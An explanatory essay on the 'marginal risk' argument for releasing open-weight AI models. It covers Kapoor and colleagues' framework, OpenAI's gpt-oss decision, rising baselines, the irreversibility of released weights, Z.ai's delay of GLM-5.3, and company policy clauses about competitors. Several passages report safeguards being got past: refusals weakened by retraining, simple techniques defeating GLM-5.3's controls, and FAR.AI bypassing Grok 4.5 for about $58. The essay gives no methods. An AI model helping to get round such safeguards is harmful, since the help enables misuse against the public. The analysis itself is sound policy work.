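1. An adversary can already get a certain level of help from an unaligned model.
2. The new model, in the form the adversary can reach, offers no more help than that.
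3. Releasing the new model changes nothing else that affects misuse.
4. The release therefore adds little risk.

The conclusion is about marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what existing models and other resources already make possible. This added risk can be large. When the three premises are true, the conclusion follows. For example, someone who can already download a hundred equally capable models that don't refuse requests gains almost nothing from one more. People disagree about how often the premises are true and how a developer could find out.

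### The case for measuring marginal risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) give the best-known statement of the approach in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They objected to research that showed an open-weight model could help with something harmful without establishing whether the help was new. For example, a language model may give accurate information about dangerous pathogens, but such information is also available on the internet.

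The framework by Kapoor and colleagues has six steps. The analyst describes the threat and who would carry it out, the risk that exists without open-weight models, and the defences that exist without them. The analyst then presents evidence that these models add to the risk, assesses how easily new defences could deal with the added risk, and states the assumptions and uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework to seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse, and found six of the analyses incomplete. Those six studies had not shown an increase in risk, but this doesn't mean the risks were low.

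Kapoor and colleagues reached different conclusions in their two examples. They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws. Attackers had used such tools for years, Kapoor and colleagues knew of no malicious user who had succeeded with an open-weight model, and defenders could run the same searches with better access to their own systems. They judged the marginal risk considerable for fake sexual images of real people. Photoshop had long made such images possible, but open-weight image generators let people with no skill make them, often on a phone or laptop.

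Both judgements date from February 2024, and the one about software flaws depended on the assumptions that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that improving models would not dramatically shift the balance between attack and defence. Since then, the open-weight model Kimi K3 has completed a simulated attack on a company network. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) also reports that researchers at the company Dream found that open-source AI agents had been used in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. Applying the framework to cyber today could well lead to a different judgement.

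Kapoor and colleagues don't offer the framework as a complete rule for release decisions. It has no way to weigh the added risk against the added benefits, or to count what people lose when a developer withholds a model. It also covers only the harms that someone has thought of.

### OpenAI's decision to publish gpt-oss

OpenAI relied partly on this argument when it published gpt-oss in August 2025. Wallace and colleagues explain that because OpenAI could do little to control the model after release, they gave more weight than in earlier releases to how much it added to existing technology. One could also argue the opposite, that a developer who can't correct a mistake has more reason to ask how dangerous the model is in total.

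OpenAI made both comparisons when deciding whether to release gpt-oss. The marginal comparison was with other open-weight models. On most of the biology tests, one of these models already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss when neither had a web browser. The absolute comparison was with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had placed below its "High" capability threshold and that generally outscored gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues say these findings contributed to the decision to publish.

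They also list reasons for caution. Some margins of error were several points wide, and most of the tests were harmless substitutes for the real tasks. They judged the models only by test scores, although models with equal scores may differ in how easily someone can retrain or run them and in how often they make things up.

In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel object that OpenAI compared its model with a changing baseline, used its own internal framework and had no outside oversight. METR did review the method, however, and OpenAI acted on most of its urgent recommendations, though METR had no power to stop the release. Özcan and colleagues add that DeepSeek and Alibaba published similarly capable models within weeks, without presenting comparable tests. This supports OpenAI's belief that withholding gpt-oss would have changed little, but it also shows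 how much the outcome depends on each developer's private judgement. *Beyond the Binary*, a 2026 review of policy in several jurisdictions, likewise found no commonly adopted standard for deciding when to publish an advanced model.

### Equal scores and unequal help

The second premise is hard to establish from a table of scores alone. The fake images in Kapoor and colleagues' example were possible before open-weight image generators, so a test of what an expert could produce would have shown little change, even though the generators increased the number of people who could make such images.

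Cost can matter in the same way. On the short AISI cyber tasks that both models always solved, DeepSeek V4-Pro cost less than a fortieth as much as Claude Opus 4.5. The saving may be trivial for someone attacking a single target, but it may decide whether an attack is worth making for a criminal who wants to try thousands.

Two models can also get equal scores by succeeding on different tasks. Suppose an existing model and a new one each complete 30 of 100 harmful tasks. The new model adds nothing if both complete the same 30, but an adversary with both models can complete 60 if the tasks don't overlap. The premise that the help is already available is therefore true only if adding the new model barely raises the combined success rate of the models the adversary already has. Developers usually check instead whether the new model scores higher than the best existing one.

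The third premise, that nothing else changes, depends on how adversaries behave. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the nonprofit Centre for the Governance of AI, points out that adversaries may not know which existing model would help them most. They may keep using a famous but less useful model, or find it hard to switch, especially from a closed service to an open-weight model they must run themselves. If a well-known company releases an equally capable model with weak safeguards, more people may find the help, even though it was already available.

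A release can also reduce risk by helping defenders, a benefit that is missed when only adversaries' gains are counted. Axios reported that Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 to investigate the July 2026 breach after the guardrails on leading American models hindered its work.

### A baseline that rises with each release

Even if every developer measures marginal risk correctly, total risk can grow. Suppose the best open-weight model completes 20% of harmful tasks for an adversary, and each developer is willing to publish a model that raises the current figure by no more than five percentage points. One developer publishes a model that completes 25%, another then publishes one that completes 30%, and after eight such releases the figure is 60%. Every release followed the rule, but the same developers might have refused to publish a model that raised the figure from 20% to 60% in one step.

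Wallace and colleagues warn that, under their own method, a series of open-weight releases could reach dangerous levels of capability without any single clear jump. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) compares this problem to the story of the frog that doesn't notice the water heating up. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls it a slippery slope and argues that developers must not base each open-weight release on a comparison with the last.

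Developers often don't make clear which baseline they are using. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* reviews developers' safety policies and finds them inconsistent about whether they compare a model with a world before modern AI or with the riskiest models already available. A claim of "little added risk" could therefore mean little added risk compared with the technology of 2023 or with last month's release.

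Defenders of the marginal approach can reply that a fixed baseline also produces bad decisions. Against a 2023 baseline, a new model would look dangerous even if it were identical to one that millions of people had already downloaded. Blocking it would protect nobody, and people would lose whatever benefits it offered. The rule would also mainly restrict careful developers, since careless ones would ignore it.

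Another reply is that society's defences can improve along with the models, and the *International AI Safety Report* says this could keep marginal risk low. In the example, the 60% would fall if organisations fixed the weaknesses that the tasks exploit. But comparing two models doesn't show whether organisations have done so.

One compromise is to combine the marginal rule with an absolute ceiling, as Wallace and colleagues recommend. With a ceiling of 40%, the developers in the example could publish four models but not the fifth. The marginal rule would still let them publish models equivalent to existing ones, and the ceiling would keep small increases from adding up to more than 40%. OpenAI applied both kinds of limit in its decision on gpt-oss, so the rising baseline is a weaker objection to that decision than to the marginal argument alone.

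The ceiling works only while every developer respects it. Once one developer publishes a model above it, the next can say that the help is already available. That claim becomes more accurate as more developers reason this way, because each publishes in the expectation that the others will anyway.

### Weights that nobody can recall

A test before release compares models using the tools and training methods available at the time, but people keep improving those after the weights are public. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) accepts that an open-weight model adds minimal risk if it merely repeats what is already cheap and accessible, but warns that this comparison doesn't settle how much harm may follow. It gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, whose stronger reasoning makes misuse more practical if its refusals are easy to get around. Users can weaken those refusals further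 by retraining the model. The framework advises developers to test again after any material change, such as new tools or training methods. If a later test gives a worrying result, developers can use it to plan their next release, but they can't recall weights they have already published.

Permanence makes the most difference when the existing help comes from a closed model. The closed model's owner could fix its safeguards or withdraw it, but copies of an open-weight model would remain available. An open-weight release can therefore add risk even if adversaries can already get past the safeguards of an equally capable closed model cheaply, as FAR.AI did with Grok 4.5 for about $58. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations* makes this distinction when it advises against relying only on comparisons with other available models. If the existing help comes from an equally capable open-weight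 model, adversaries already have it permanently, so permanence is a much weaker objection to the argument that the release adds little.

In OpenAI's study, Wallace and colleagues used a helpful-only version of o3 as a stand-in for what adversaries might get from o3 by evading its safeguards or splitting up their requests. OpenAI could still restrict o3, so the comparison with it can't show that the same help was permanently available. The comparison with DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 is better evidence of permanent availability because their weights were already public.

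*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) calls the problem an "irreversibility dilemma" and concludes that this makes work before an open-weight release more important. A developer can act on this by delaying the release or by giving the model to a small group first.

### Safeguards on closed models as open-weight models catch up

Some people make the reverse argument that there is little point in safeguarding a closed model if an open-weight model will soon offer the same help without safeguards.

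This argument rightly counts the drawbacks of safeguards. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20% of computing power. Safeguards also turn away people with good reasons to ask, as Hugging Face found. They provide less protection in return for these drawbacks when an adversary can get the same help from a free download.

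The argument is strongest for an older closed model on tasks where an open-weight model has caught up. GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 on AISI's short cyber tasks four months after Opus 4.6 came out. From then on, the safeguards on Opus 4.6 withheld little help with such tasks from anyone able to run GLM-5.2. But GLM-5.2 still did worse than Opus 4.6 on the long network attack, so the safeguards still restricted access to better help with that task.

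The argument is weak for the newest closed models. By the time GLM-5.2 caught up with Opus 4.6, Claude Mythos Preview could do far more than either. Safeguards on the leading models limit misuse of the capabilities that open-weight models still lack, and those capabilities change as new models are released. The safeguards would lose most of their value only if open-weight models matched the closed ones at release, or if the remaining lead made no difference to any harmful task.

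Safeguards on an older model can still be useful in ways that scores don't measure. Monitoring can expose misuse, and some misusers would probably never set up an open-weight model.

### What defenders can do with the time

AISI treats the lag as the time defenders have to prepare. While only closed models have a new ability, defenders can use it but most adversaries can't use it freely. AISI notes that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre already urges organisations to strengthen their basic security and adopt AI-assisted defences.

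The time has two kinds of value. It postpones the harm, and it lets defenders reduce the harm that comes later. Suppose an ability would lead to h successful attacks a month once it is freely available. If it becomes available after a lag of L months, and preparation during the lag prevents a share d of later attacks, then the number of attacks avoided over T months is

attacks avoided = hL + hd(T − L)

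In a hypothetical case with 10 attacks a month, a six-month delay avoids 60 attacks. If preparation during the delay prevents 30% of later attacks, it avoids another 54 within two years of the start of the delay, or 162 within five years. The formula assumes that defenders would not have made the same improvements soon after the attacks began. If they would have, the benefit of preparing early shrinks over time.

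Cyber defenders can do a lot in six months. A model that finds flaws for an attacker can also find them for the software's owner, and once the owner has repaired a flaw and users have installed the repair, no later model can exploit it on their systems. But a list of flaws, like the one Anthropic's restricted programme for Mythos Preview produced, still has to be turned into repairs. Small organisations may take months to install updates, some old equipment never gets them, and new software brings new flaws. The lag therefore helps well-run organisations more than neglected ones.

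The lag also preserves one assumption behind Kapoor and colleagues' low estimate for software flaws, that defenders have better access to the best tools. If open-weight models caught up completely, defenders would still know their own systems better than attackers do, but would no longer have the better model.

There are fewer quick fixes in biology. Özcan and colleagues suggest stricter screening of orders for synthetic DNA, which could stop an adversary whichever model he used. Kapoor and colleagues also think the stronger defences may be at stages after an adversary has obtained information. But such measures need many companies and governments to cooperate, and a few months with a better model doesn't bring that about. In the example above, if six months of preparation prevented only 2% of later attempts instead of 30%, it would account for about 4 of the 64 attacks avoided over two years,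 and the delay would account for the rest.

Delay can still be valuable in biology, because preventing one successful attack could save many lives. It might also give slower measures time to take effect, but only if governments and companies have started on them. Nobody has measured the current lag in biology well, so defenders can't plan around it as confidently as AISI's results allow in cyber.

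### Z.ai's delay of GLM-5.3

In August 2026, Z.ai, a developer of open-weight models, created some of this time itself. It announced that GLM-5.3 was so capable at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls. During that time, only selected security partners could use the model, in controlled environments.

According to Z.ai figures reported by Axios, the model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On ExploitBench, it trailed only those two among the models Z.ai tested. Z.ai also said that its GLM models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity, including some in the Linux kernel. It offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers.

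The delay let partners look for flaws before the public had the weights. Anthropic's programme for Mythos Preview follows the same idea, but Z.ai's schedule was much shorter. Z.ai acknowledged that its control would end when it published the weights. Two weeks may be enough to fix a serious flaw in a well-maintained project, but it is seldom enough for all its users to install the fix.

Epoch AI estimates that GLM-5.3 is six to seven months behind closed models on cyber tasks, which is less favorable than Z.ai's own comparison. If that is right, the two-week delay made up only about 7% of the time defenders had. The controls seem to have done little to prevent misuse, since simple techniques usually got past the model's safeguards when Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic tested them. Early access for defenders was probably the more useful part of the delay, and a longer delay would have extended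 that access.

### Company policies on other developers' releases

Several companies have written the marginal-risk argument into their safety policies. These policies require stronger safeguards as models become more dangerous, but they also cover the case where another developer releases a comparable model without those safeguards. Williams and colleagues found such provisions, explicit or implied, in at least six of the thirteen policies published by October 2025.

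| Policy | When it applies | What the company may do | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Another developer builds or releases a model with "High" or "Critical" capability without comparable safeguards | Adjust the safeguards it requires in that area | Confirm the facts rigorously, find no meaningful increase in overall risk, announce the change, and stay more protective than the other developer |
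| Anthropic, May 2025 (since replaced) | Another developer passes, or is about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards and poses a serious risk | Lower its required safeguards | Acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Its model is not meaningfully more capable than public models with weaker security | Adjust the recommended level of security | The clause lists none |

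OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* also requires the company to share information showing that its safeguards remain stronger than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) took the clause to mean that OpenAI would consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. The wording allows this, but only under the listed conditions.

OpenAI was still applying the framework in September 2026. *Path to Astra* classed Astra as OpenAI's first model with "Critical" cyber capability and said it needed stronger safeguards. Constantin reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework, so the clause may change.

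When Anthropic replaced its policy in February 2026, Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause development for lack of adequate safeguards if it didn't have a significant lead over competitors. This goes further than the earlier clause because it makes decisions about developing models, not just protecting them, depend on what competitors do.

Google DeepMind's clause is about security, which mainly means protecting a model's weights from theft. The reasoning is that thieves gain little from stealing weights no better than those they can download. The policy also describes some safeguards as having much less social value unless the whole industry adopts them.

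Meta's 2025 policy makes the comparison part of its definition of danger. A model reaches the "critical" threshold only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur "without this particular model". If two companies released equally dangerous models on the same day, the scenario could still occur if either one were missing, so a strict reading would put neither over the threshold. Williams and colleagues note that it is unclear how Meta applies the definition.

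Williams and colleagues' main criticism of these clauses is that a company can rarely verify the facts on which the clauses depend. The company would have to establish that the other model is equally capable and has weaker safeguards, and that relaxing its own safeguards would leave the total risk about the same. Companies struggle to assess even their own models, they keep some of their safeguards confidential, and competitive pressure gives them a reason to judge in their own favour.

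Open-weight models make the first two tasks easier. Anyone can test them, and it is widely known that users can remove their refusals. The third task remains difficult because it depends on whether adversaries would find the other model, switch to it, and gain nothing from using both.

OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the other developer also means little when that developer has released an open-weight model without working safeguards, because almost any protection satisfies it. The promise does set a real minimum against a closed rival. In the open-weight case, the main limit is the condition that overall risk must not rise meaningfully, and OpenAI decides whether its own change meets that condition.

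The capability levels are also broad, so two models can both count as "High" when one is far more capable than the other. An open-weight model that had barely reached that level could trigger the clause for a closed model near the top of it, and catching the difference would require a careful assessment of overall risk. Under OpenAI's framework, its safety advisers are also supposed to consider the risk from other companies' deployments whenever they judge whether safeguards are sufficient. A competitor's release could therefore influence an ordinary decision without OpenAI announcing that it had used the clause.

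If many companies have such clauses, one careless release could lead the others to lower their safeguards one after another. Williams and colleagues call this a race to the bottom, and doubt that a regulator in another industry would accept the reasoning. An airline would probably not be allowed to cut its safety measures because a competitor had more deaths. They also describe a legal difficulty, using the example of a worker who becomes ill after working in five asbestos mines, when exposure in any two would have been enough. Each mine's operator could argue that the worker would have become ill anyway, but courts in some places would hold all five liable.

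The companies' position still has some merit. A safeguard that protects nobody costs money and frustrates legitimate users, and the public may be worse off if a careful company loses its customers to a careless one. The clauses at least make companies state their reasons in advance, and OpenAI's clause would require the company to admit publicly that it had lowered its standards.

Later in 2026, however, OpenAI paused training and held back GPT-6.1 Astra to meet its own safety standards, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), though much of the concern was about how its models behaved rather than about malicious users. In December, OpenAI proposed common safety standards, partly so that companies taking more precautions would not be at a disadvantage, according to the Greek news site InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Standards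 that every developer followed would remove the main reason for the clauses. But the proposal leaves enforcement open, and the standards could not remove open-weight models that people have already downloaded.
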